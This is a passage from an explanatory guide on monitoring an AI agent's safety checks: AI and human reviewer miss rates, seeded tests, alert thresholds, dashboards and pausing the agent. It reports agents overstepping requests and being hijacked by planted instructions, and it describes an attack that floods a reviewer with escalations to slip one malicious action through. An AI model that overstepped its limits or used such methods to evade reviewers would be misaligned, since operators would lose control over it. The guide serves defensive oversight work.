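In Apollo Research's tests, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic had access to part of the test set while making the changes. On attacks it had never seen, the revised reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. These attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the miss rate on everyday work could be quite different.

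An end-to-end attack test reveals little about the reviewer when the model itself resists almost every attack. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of several models with planted instructions. None succeeded against three Claude models with AI review on. But even in bypass mode, without review, only 0.09 percent of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03 percent succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with AI review. This drop is better evidence that a reviewer helped, although OpenAI has since updated it.

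An independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, produced a much worse figure. It tested Claude Code's permission system in spring 2026 with deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the same title, the system let through 81 percent of dangerous actions in a test with 253 actions that changed something. Many of these were file edits that never reached the AI reviewer. The figure therefore combines wrong verdicts with gaps in coverage, and a company should count the two separately because a better reviewer can't catch an action it never receives.

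Yan's experiment also gives less reason to prefer AI review. Automated review let through about 46 percent of the actions that overstepped the request, compared with 40 percent when people approved each action. The experiment had so few participants that the gap could easily be due to chance.

Even the better results leave a substantial risk. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's AI reviewer would have let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. At that rate, an agent that attempted ten dangerous actions a week would get about 57 a year past the reviewer.

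### Seeded tests

A company can test its reviewers by sending them planted dangerous requests and counting how many they deny. Repeating one obvious request every hour is enough to show that the check is running. To measure the share of dangerous requests that reviewers approve, the company needs a varied set, including some that are hard to recognize as dangerous. It also needs harmless requests that look similar, to reveal reviewers who reject anything unusual.

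*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a standard that includes such tests. An Agent Reliability Profile is a bank's record of what a particular agent may do, in what setting, how independently and under which controls, with the evidence for each claim. In tier T2, a person approves every material action. In tier T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

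The proposal assigns an agent's tier by what people do in practice, so an agent belongs in T3 if its approval log consistently shows reflexive acceptance, even if the software asks for approval every time. Because the usual indicators are ambiguous, the proposal adds a "habituation test." The bank occasionally inserts a proposed action that is materially wrong, stops it from running whatever the verdict, and records whether the approver caught it.

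For the cost-cutting agent, a seeded test for engineers could work like this:

1. The test software creates a request to delete a dummy database that looks like one in use, and stores a test label where the engineer can't see it.
2. The request joins the ordinary queue, with the same format and amount of detail as a real one.
3. The engineer approves or rejects it.
4. The software records the verdict and discards the action before it reaches any tool.
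5. The engineer learns immediately that it was a test and what gave it away.

The software should discard the test action even if the engineer rejects it, so that the agent never receives a denial for something it didn't propose. As a second safeguard, the credentials attached to the test should not work on any real database. Anthropic's method of changing only the text of a real prompt also prevented damage. In production, however, the company would then have to show the engineer the original request, because the engineer's verdict on the false text doesn't apply to it.

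Airports have long used a similar method. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe systems that project pre-recorded X-ray images of weapons and bombs onto images of passengers' bags. Real threats are so rare that, without these systems, screeners would get little practice and nobody could tell how well they detect threats. Many countries require the systems, and airports also use the results to identify screeners who detect threats too poorly.

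The practice shows that seeded tests can become a routine part of security work, but it doesn't show that they would make engineers better at approving agents' actions. The projected images sometimes contain artifacts or show implausible situations, which could make the tests less effective. Similarly, an engineer may learn that any request involving a database called "dummy-7" is a test. The company can reduce this problem by basing tests on real requests and past incidents.

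The number of tests determines how much the result means. If engineers catch 80 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence intervals are:

| Seeded tests | Caught | Plausible range for the catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% |

At two tests a week, the company would need almost a year to run 100, and the average wait in the earlier queue model would rise from four hours to five. At five a week, it would need only 20 weeks, but the average wait would rise to eight hours. Frequent tests may also make engineers more alert, so the measured catch rate could be higher than the rate without tests.

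AI reviewers are easier than human reviewers to test on many requests. The company can run hundreds of stored requests through a copy of the reviewer and repeat the test after every change to its model or instructions. By the rule of three, the reviewer would have to deny 300 dangerous requests without a miss before the company could be 95 percent confident that the reviewer misses at most 1 percent of such requests. The 300 requests would have to differ from one another in more than minor details.

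Testing people can damage trust. The Agent Reliability Profile proposal calls for labor protections and safeguards against punitive use. The company should tell engineers that tests occur, but not when, and report results only for the team as a whole. If five engineers share 100 tests a year, each would have about 20, which is far too few to compare them fairly. An engineer who fears punishment may also start rejecting every unusual request, so the company should watch for a rise in mistaken rejections.

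The proposal does not establish whether performance on such tests predicts how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. Until someone studies this, a good result is weaker evidence about other kinds of danger than about those in the test set.

### Second reviews of approved actions

A company can instead have someone review a random sample of approved actions a second time. The sample comes from the agent's real work, so the company doesn't have to invent dangerous requests or give engineers disguised tests. But the actions have usually run before the second review, so this method measures mistakes without preventing them.

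In the example week, engineers examined 100 of the AI reviewer's 740 approvals and found 3 that they would have wanted to decide themselves. If they conclude that the reviewer should have denied one of the three, the estimate for the week is about 7 wrong approvals, which is the number used to calculate the 64 percent miss rate at the start of this section. But because the sample contains only one mistake, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 5.4 percent of approvals, or about 1 to 40 wrong approvals a week. The miss rate could therefore be roughly 25 to 90 percent.

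The company can get a better estimate by sampling risky actions more heavily. If 60 of the 740 approvals were deletions, engineers could examine all 60 and a random 40 of the other 680. When estimating the total, the company would then have to count each of those 40 as 17 approvals, or the deletions would count for too much.

As in the labeling of blocks, the sample should include both approved and denied actions, and the second reviewer should see what the first one saw but not the verdicts. Information that emerged later should be considered in a separate step, because approving a deletion may have been reasonable at the time even if the deletion caused harm.

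Yu and colleagues suggest a second inspection when one person has approved many requests in a row. Such runs are common even with careful review. At an approval rate of 97 percent, there is about a 22 percent chance that a reviewer will approve all of any particular 50 requests. A long run is a reasonable basis for choosing actions to inspect, but it is poor evidence against the reviewer. The company should keep actions chosen this way out of the random sample.

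Second reviews also depend on the second reviewer's attention. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer missed, so a hurried engineer checking an AI reviewer's approvals might catch almost none of its mistakes. The AI reviewer, by contrast, blocked 800 of the 910 commands that the testers approved.

The example company could use this difference by running its AI reviewer in log-only mode on actions that engineers approve. With about 30 human approvals a week, this would cost little, and a second engineer could examine every disagreement. The AI reviewer has already escalated these actions for lack of information, so it would need the engineer's reasons and any new facts to help much. The company's random sample should still include some cases where the two agree, because human and AI reviewers both approved the same 110 of the 1,053 dangerous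 commands in Anthropic's experiment.

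## Alert thresholds and dashboards

The damage from a broken check continues until someone acts. If the example company's deletion rule fails at 18:00 and nobody notices until 9:00 the next morning, the cost-cutting agent will have taken about 900 actions in between. But if the company alerted an engineer to every block, the engineer would get 65 messages a week, 56 of them about harmless actions, and would soon stop reading them.

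### Pages, tickets and charts

A page interrupts someone immediately, even at night. A ticket is a task for working hours, and people see a chart only when they look at it. Rabenstein (2016), in conference slides that draw on experience at the music service SoundCloud, distinguishes the three by the response they require: immediate action, eventual action, or none.

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* reserves pages for urgent problems that someone can act on and that require thought, because an engineer can respond with urgency only a few times a day. For safety checks, a workable rule is to page someone if they can act now and if waiting until working hours might let the agent make an irreversible change. A deletion rule that stops working at 2 a.m. meets both conditions. A 15 percent expiry rate for approval requests should open a ticket instead, since nobody can recruit approvers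 at that hour. A 20 percent rise in blocked actions should only appear on a chart until someone knows what it means.

Google also wants pages to concern problems that users notice or are about to notice. Taken literally, that would rule out most alerts about safety checks, because customers don't notice when a deletion rule is off. Seeded tests can still justify a page. If a test request to delete a dummy database gets through by the agent's route, the check has failed, even though no customer has lost anything.

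Google also advises against paging someone when the response is always the same, because software can carry it out. The example company's software could pause the agent automatically and leave the investigation until morning. At savings of $20,000 a week, a pause over the 16 hours between shifts costs about $1,900, which is little compared with losing a customer database. The software would then need to page someone only if the pause fails, or if the agent has already made an unchecked deletion that someone might still reverse. But pausing an agent that repairs outages could prolong an outage, so a failed check on that agent should page someone immediately.

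### Fixed limits, past variation and service targets

A fixed limit suits a measure whose acceptable value is known in advance. For example, the number of unchecked deletions should be zero, and a request that expires after eight staffed hours needs attention before then. Fixed limits are easy to understand but go out of date as the agent's workload grows. A limit of 100 blocks a week is reasonable for an agent that takes 10,000 actions a week, but the agent would routinely exceed it at 20,000.

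The company can instead derive limits from past variation. It averages 65 blocks a week. If blocks were independent, the standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically fall from the average, would be √65, or about 8. Counts more than three standard deviations from the average, below 41 or above 89, would be rare. But 30 of the 65 blocks came from six servers that the agent tried to shrink five times each. If retries always come in groups like that, the standard deviation is about 14 and the limits become 24 and 106. The company would be safest calculating the standard deviation from several months of weekly counts.

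Alert thresholds based on recent data can miss slow deterioration because they rise with it. If missing verdicts rise by 2 percent a week, they almost triple in a year, yet each week is only about 5 percent above the average of the previous four. A check that has been off since the first day, as Anthropic's classifiers were on its contractor platforms, has a normal count of zero, so a zero triggers no alert. Google avoids systems that try to learn thresholds, except for simple rules that detect unexpected changes in traffic.

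A service-level objective (SLO) sets the share of events that must go well, and the remainder is the allowance for errors, often called an error budget. SLOs work well for frequent events where a single failure does little harm, but poorly for disasters, because a target of stopping 99.9 percent of dangerous deletions would still allow one in a thousand. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes zero tolerance for prohibited actions, along with a limit on needless refusals and escalations so that an agent can't pass its safety tests by escalating everything.

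### Silence alerts

A sudden absence of blocks may mean a check has stopped working. If blocks occur independently at an average of *m* per period, the chance of a period with none is e^(−*m*).

At 65 blocks a week, the company expects 9.3 a day. The chance of a day with none is about 1 in 11,000, so such a day almost certainly means something has changed. The AI reviewer makes only 15 denials a week, so an alert for any day without one would go off falsely on about 12 percent of days.

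The remedy is a longer window. The chance of seeing no events falls to about 1 in 1,000 when the company expects seven, because e^(−7) is about 0.0009:

| Count | Weekly average | Time in which the company expects seven |
|---|---|---|
| All blocks | 65 | 18 hours |
| AI reviewer's denials | 15 | 3.3 days |
| Blocks by the payment-record rule | 12 | 4.1 days |
| Blocks by the spending limit | 8 | 6.1 days |

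The chance of 1 in 1,000 applies to a single window, but software that checks continuously has many opportunities to raise a false alarm. An alert that fires after any 3.3 days without a denial would raise a false alarm about every 17 months.

Clustered retries make this calculation much less reliable. The 65 blocks involved only 41 distinct actions. If the agent makes all its retries within a few minutes, the calculation should use 41, which raises the chance of an empty day to about 1 in 350. The 41 actions came from 25 tasks. If all the blocks in a task occur close together, about one day in 36 will be empty, and the alert will misfire about ten times a year rather than once in 30 years.

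The company could therefore count tasks with at least one block and alert only after two days without such a task. Measuring the window in proposed actions, about 2,800 for two days, would be better still, because an idle agent proposes no actions to block.

When a silence alert fires, the software should run the seeded tests for every rule and contact someone only if a test fails. The alert is mainly a backup for rules that have no test. If it tracks only the total, it can't reveal a single missing rule. The total fell from 50 to 38 in the week when the payment-record rule was off.

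### A 99.5 percent target for verdicts

Suppose the company wants 99.5 percent of AI reviews to return a usable verdict each week. With 800 reviews, that allows four missing verdicts. The example week had five, so 99.4 percent of reviews returned a usable verdict and the company missed its target.

A single week with more than four missing verdicts, the weekly limit, is weak evidence that the AI reviewer has a problem. A reviewer that averages four a week would exceed the limit by chance in 37 percent of weeks, and one that averages two would exceed it in about 5 percent. Over four weeks, the limit is 16. A reviewer that averages two a week would exceed that only 0.4 percent of the time, while one that averages eight would almost always exceed it. The company could chart the weekly count and open a ticket when the four-week total exceeds 16.

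The calculation must include missing verdicts in the denominator. If the company left out its five missing verdicts, it would score 795 out of 795 instead of 795 out of 800. Song counts an inconclusive result as a failure for safety rules, but for quality rules leaves it out of the calculation and reports it separately.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose giving the agent more freedom while plenty of the allowance is left, and sending more of its actions to human review as the allowance runs out. The extra reviews could overwhelm the example company. Sending engineers a quarter of the 740 actions that the AI reviewer approves would add 185 requests a week, and one engineer can decide only 50. It would be safer to give the agent less to do when the allowance runs low.

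### Burn-rate alerts at five reviews an hour

Waiting four weeks is too slow if the AI reviewer stops answering. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends alerts based on the burn rate, which is how fast a service uses up its allowance for errors. At a burn rate of 1, the allowance runs out exactly at the end of the period. Google suggests paging someone when the rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes.

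The figure of 14.4 comes from deciding to page someone once a problem has used 2 percent of a 30-day allowance within an hour. Thirty days contain 720 hours, and 2 percent of 720 is 14.4. Splunk's *Burn rate alerts* lists the same threshold for its monitoring product. The five-minute condition makes the alert stop soon after the problem does, instead of up to an hour later.

This works badly for the example company. Its 800 reviews a week average 4.8 an hour, so a single missing verdict makes the hourly failure rate 21 percent, or 42 times the allowed 0.5 percent. The five-minute window usually contains only that one review, so its failure rate is 100 percent. Every missing verdict would therefore trigger a page, and the example week would have had five. This happens because the company's 30-day allowance is only 17 missing verdicts, and 2 percent of that is about a third of a verdict.

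Google's slower alert, which fires at a burn rate of 6 over six hours, has the same fault. Six hours contain about 29 reviews, and one missing verdict among them produces a burn rate of 7. Relaxing the target to 99 percent doesn't fix the one-hour alert, because a single failure would still produce a burn rate of 21.

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum number of failures, such as three missing verdicts within an hour. If the usual five a week occur at random, three will fall within the same hour about once in nine years. A complete outage would trigger the alert after about 40 minutes.

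Google's suggestions for services with little traffic include sending artificial requests, as the company already does with its seeded tests. If it sends a test every ten minutes and alerts after two in a row get no verdict, it will detect an outage within about 20 minutes. Google warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures of real ones. A short test might always get a verdict while reviews with long transcripts time out, which is another reason to keep the tests out of the percentage.

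Another of Google's options is to combine related services. If ten similar agents share one AI reviewer, it handles 48 reviews an hour, and a single missing verdict produces a burn rate of about 4. But with 20 agents, one could lose every verdict without triggering the alert. Google also suggests retrying failed requests, so that a brief network fault doesn't count as a failure.

The alert can also fail to fire when the target is low. If the company wants engineers to decide 90 percent of requests on time, the burn rate can never exceed 10, even if they decide none on time, so an alert set at 14.4 would never fire.

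### Alarm limits from control rooms

Refineries and power stations have dealt with excessive alarms for decades. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, reports that staff at the Milford Haven refinery faced a barrage of alarms for five hours before the major incident there in 1994.

The best-known guide is EEMUA 191, which EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, first published in 1999. The current edition is the fourth, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Two standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, align with the guide. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarizes their targets, using the guide's third edition:

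| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time with more alarms than an operator can handle | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms by priority | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | No figure given |

The first target assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the effect. Emerson, which sells control systems, says the targets rest largely on the practical experience of the companies that helped write the documents. They are therefore informed judgments rather than experimental findings. The IChemE Safety Centre says the targets apply to process industries with central control rooms and that other industries need to recalibrate them.

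Operators in a control room watch alarms as their main job, while the example company's engineer also handles approvals and other work. One alarm every ten minutes would be 48 in an eight-hour shift, far above Google's few pages a day. Even a handful of alerts can make approvals slower. If alerts took up one hour of the engineer's day, capacity would fall from 1.25 approval decisions an hour to about 1.1, and the average wait in the queue model would rise from 4 hours to almost 11.

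A company can check whether it has set its alert priorities well by counting the alerts at each level. If half of its safety alerts are pages, it has probably given too many of them the highest priority.

HSE also says that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An alert can't leave enough time to respond to actions as fast as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

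Control room operators can silence an alarm for a limited time, after which it comes back automatically. This is called shelving. The company could shelve alerts during maintenance, and could do the same with rules. The engineer who switched off the payment-record rule to move data would then not have had to remember to switch it back on.

### Alerts that fail silently

Alerts can break just as checks can. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes 22 failures that went unnoticed in one personal-assistant agent system. A monitoring program stopped and stayed off for seven days because nothing was monitoring it. For months, 67 checks ran an empty command and recorded a pass each time. During a nine-hour outage, three separate alarms failed, partly because a quiet-hours filter also suppressed messages on the emergency channel.

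People found about 70 percent of the failures by looking at the system's output. Wu included only failures that the automated tests had missed, so this doesn't show that people outperform tests in general. It does support Wu's practice of setting aside 30 minutes a week to examine the output without writing any code. The example company's engineers could spend that time reading a few of the agent's changes.

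Alerts should also travel by a route that doesn't depend on the system they monitor. *Muslim* (2026) describes a voice assistant for questions about Islam that could stop responding while its website kept working, so checking the website didn't detect the failure. The developers made the assistant send a regular heartbeat to a service outside both the assistant and the website, and that service treats a late heartbeat as an outage.

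Following Google's suggestion to consider removing alert rules that fire less than once a quarter would be a mistake for safety checks, because an alert for a disabled deletion rule should almost never fire. Wu instead suggests breaking something deliberately to confirm that the alert fires. The company could do this every quarter by disabling a rule that protects only a dummy database.

### A dashboard in five panels

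The order of the panels matters because people look at the top first. In the week when the payment-record rule was off, a dashboard that opened with savings would have shown the agent's best week ever. The readings below are invented:

| Panel | Readings |
|---|---|
| 1. Are the checks running? | Last known-bad test denied 4 minutes ago; all rules enforced; coverage 99.9%; 5 of 800 verdicts missing |
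| 2. What did they decide? | Rules blocked 50 actions; the AI reviewer denied 15; engineers rejected 4 |
| 3. Who is waiting? | AI reviewer: 95th percentile 8 seconds, 99th percentile 25 seconds; engineers: 4 requests pending, oldest 7 hours, 6 of 40 expired |
| 4. How often were verdicts wrong? | 56 of 65 blocks mistaken; 1 of 100 sampled AI approvals wrong; engineers caught 16 of 20 seeded tests |
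| 5. Cost and results | $20,000 saved; 94% of tasks finished; no outages |

The first panel can show normal values even when a rule without a seeded test is off. The coverage percentage also doesn't show how severe the unchecked actions are. Coverage was 99.9 percent even though a script deleted files every night without a check, so the panel should list each unchecked deletion.

The second panel doesn't show whether the decisions were right. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail for agents, treats block rates and disagreements between rule versions only as ways to find cases worth examining. The panel's data may also be incomplete. For example, the overview in AWS's gateway dashboard uses a sample of records. If a dashboard sampled one record in 100, it would have about a 50% chance of showing no blocks for a week that had 65.

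The choice of percentile can hide slow reviews in the third panel. *Persona Guardrail* reports a test under increasing load in which the 90th percentile stayed below the 100-millisecond limit throughout, but the 99th exceeded it at 30 requests a second. AWS's overview shows only average latency. The panel also can't distinguish careful decisions from hasty ones or show which approvals are outdated because conditions have changed.

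The fourth panel changes slowly because, at two seeded tests a week, its 20 results cover ten weeks. A reviewer who became careless last week would barely affect the figure. The panel should show the dates, the number of tests and the uncertainty range, which is wide for only 20 tests.

The fifth panel counts mistaken deletions as savings. It still belongs on the dashboard, because a company that monitored only its checks could end up with a safe agent that achieves nothing.

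### Missing data and too many labels

If the server that stores decision records goes down, a badly designed dashboard will show zero blocks, zero missing verdicts and zero pending approvals. Zero blocks may look suspicious, but the other two zeros look like good results. Wu found a similar problem while investigating a backup that had failed for 60 days. The operating system had denied access to the diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty output as normal.

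Song distinguishes four lookup results: a value, a successful search that found nothing, a failed search, and out-of-date information. A failed search must never appear as a zero. On the company's dashboard, "0 blocks in 1,430 actions, updated 14:05" should look different from "no data since 13:20."

In many monitoring systems, a rule such as "three missing verdicts within an hour" can't fire when no data arrive, so the company needs a separate alert for missing data. CNCF recommends sending monitoring records in the background so that a fault in the monitoring system never holds up the agent. That is reasonable for most records, but it means the agent can keep deleting things while the records of those deletions are lost. To prevent this, the company could require the software to store the decision record before it runs any deletion.

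Too much detail can also disable monitoring. Operators break a metric down by labels, such as the name of a tool, and monitoring software typically stores a separate series of numbers for each combination of labels. Four agents, 20 tools, 30 rules and three kinds of verdict make at most 7,200 combinations. Adding each action's identifier would create 10,000 new series every week, each with a single value. CNCF warns that labels of this kind, such as session identifiers, can crash the metrics server. Identifiers belong in the logs, where an engineer can look them up after using the chart to find the relevant rule and hour.

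### Starting thresholds and when to pause the agent

Every measure needs an owner as well as a threshold. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of measurement failures in AI systems, describes how monitoring can fail when alerts reach the wrong team or when a known problem has no documented response.

No study establishes the right thresholds for these measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when monitoring should lead to a warning, a pause, a rollback or a shutdown. An asterisk in the table marks a threshold based only on judgment. The other thresholds are calculated for the example company, so a company with different volumes or targets would have to recalculate them.

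| Measure | Denominator | Starting threshold | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-bad tests that a check let through | Tests sent | Any* | Engineer on duty | Pause the agent automatically; page if the pause fails |
| Coverage: actions that received a check | Actions that required one | Any unchecked deletion*; otherwise below 99.9%* | Platform team | Pause and page for a deletion; otherwise open a ticket |
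| Missing verdicts from the AI reviewer | Reviews requested | 3 within an hour, or more than 16 in four weeks | AI reviewer's team | Pause if the check fails open for deletions; otherwise open a ticket |
| AI reviewer latency, 95th percentile with timeouts included | Reviews requested | Above 15 seconds for a day* | AI reviewer's team | Ticket: check transcript lengths and the provider |
| Tasks with at least one block: silence | Tasks attempted | None in 2,800 actions | Owner of the rules | Run all seeded tests; pause if one gets through |
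| Tasks with at least one block: rise | Tasks attempted | 10%, twice the usual rate* | Agent's team | Read the blocked actions; pause if they suggest an attack |
| Age of the oldest pending approval | None, since it is a time | 4 staffed hours* | Engineer on duty | Decide, or pass the request to a colleague |
| Expiry rate: requests that expired | Escalated actions | 10% in a week* | Engineers' manager | Ticket: add approvers or reduce the agent's work |
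| Escalation rate: actions sent to people | Proposed actions | 0.35%, or 35 a week | Engineers' manager | Ticket: as above |
| Miss rate: seeded dangerous requests approved | Seeded dangerous requests sent | 20% over 100 tests* | Head of safety | Block that kind of action until the results improve |
| False-deny rate, estimated from a sample | Acceptable actions | 1%* | Owner of the rules | Ticket: narrow the rule behind most of the mistakes |

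A sudden burst of escalations should trigger its own alert, because an attacker could use one to exhaust the reviewer. Turan simulated an attack that hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard escalated 88 percent of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time with 50 harmless actions. When it escalated 26 percent, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100. These figures depend on Turan's assumptions about fatigue. Still, slowing the agent down is a sensible first response when a company that usually gets one request an hour gets ten.

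A pause should work without the agent's cooperation. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) argues that every safeguard should still work if an attacker fully controls the agent, and recommends limits such as circuit breakers (automatic cut-offs). The most reliable way to pause the cost-cutting agent is to revoke its credentials for the production system, because stopping only the agent's program would leave its nightly deletion script running.

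Before restoring the credentials, the company should confirm that the known-bad test gets a genuine denial and the harmless test gets an approval. An engineer should also examine every change made since the last successful test.
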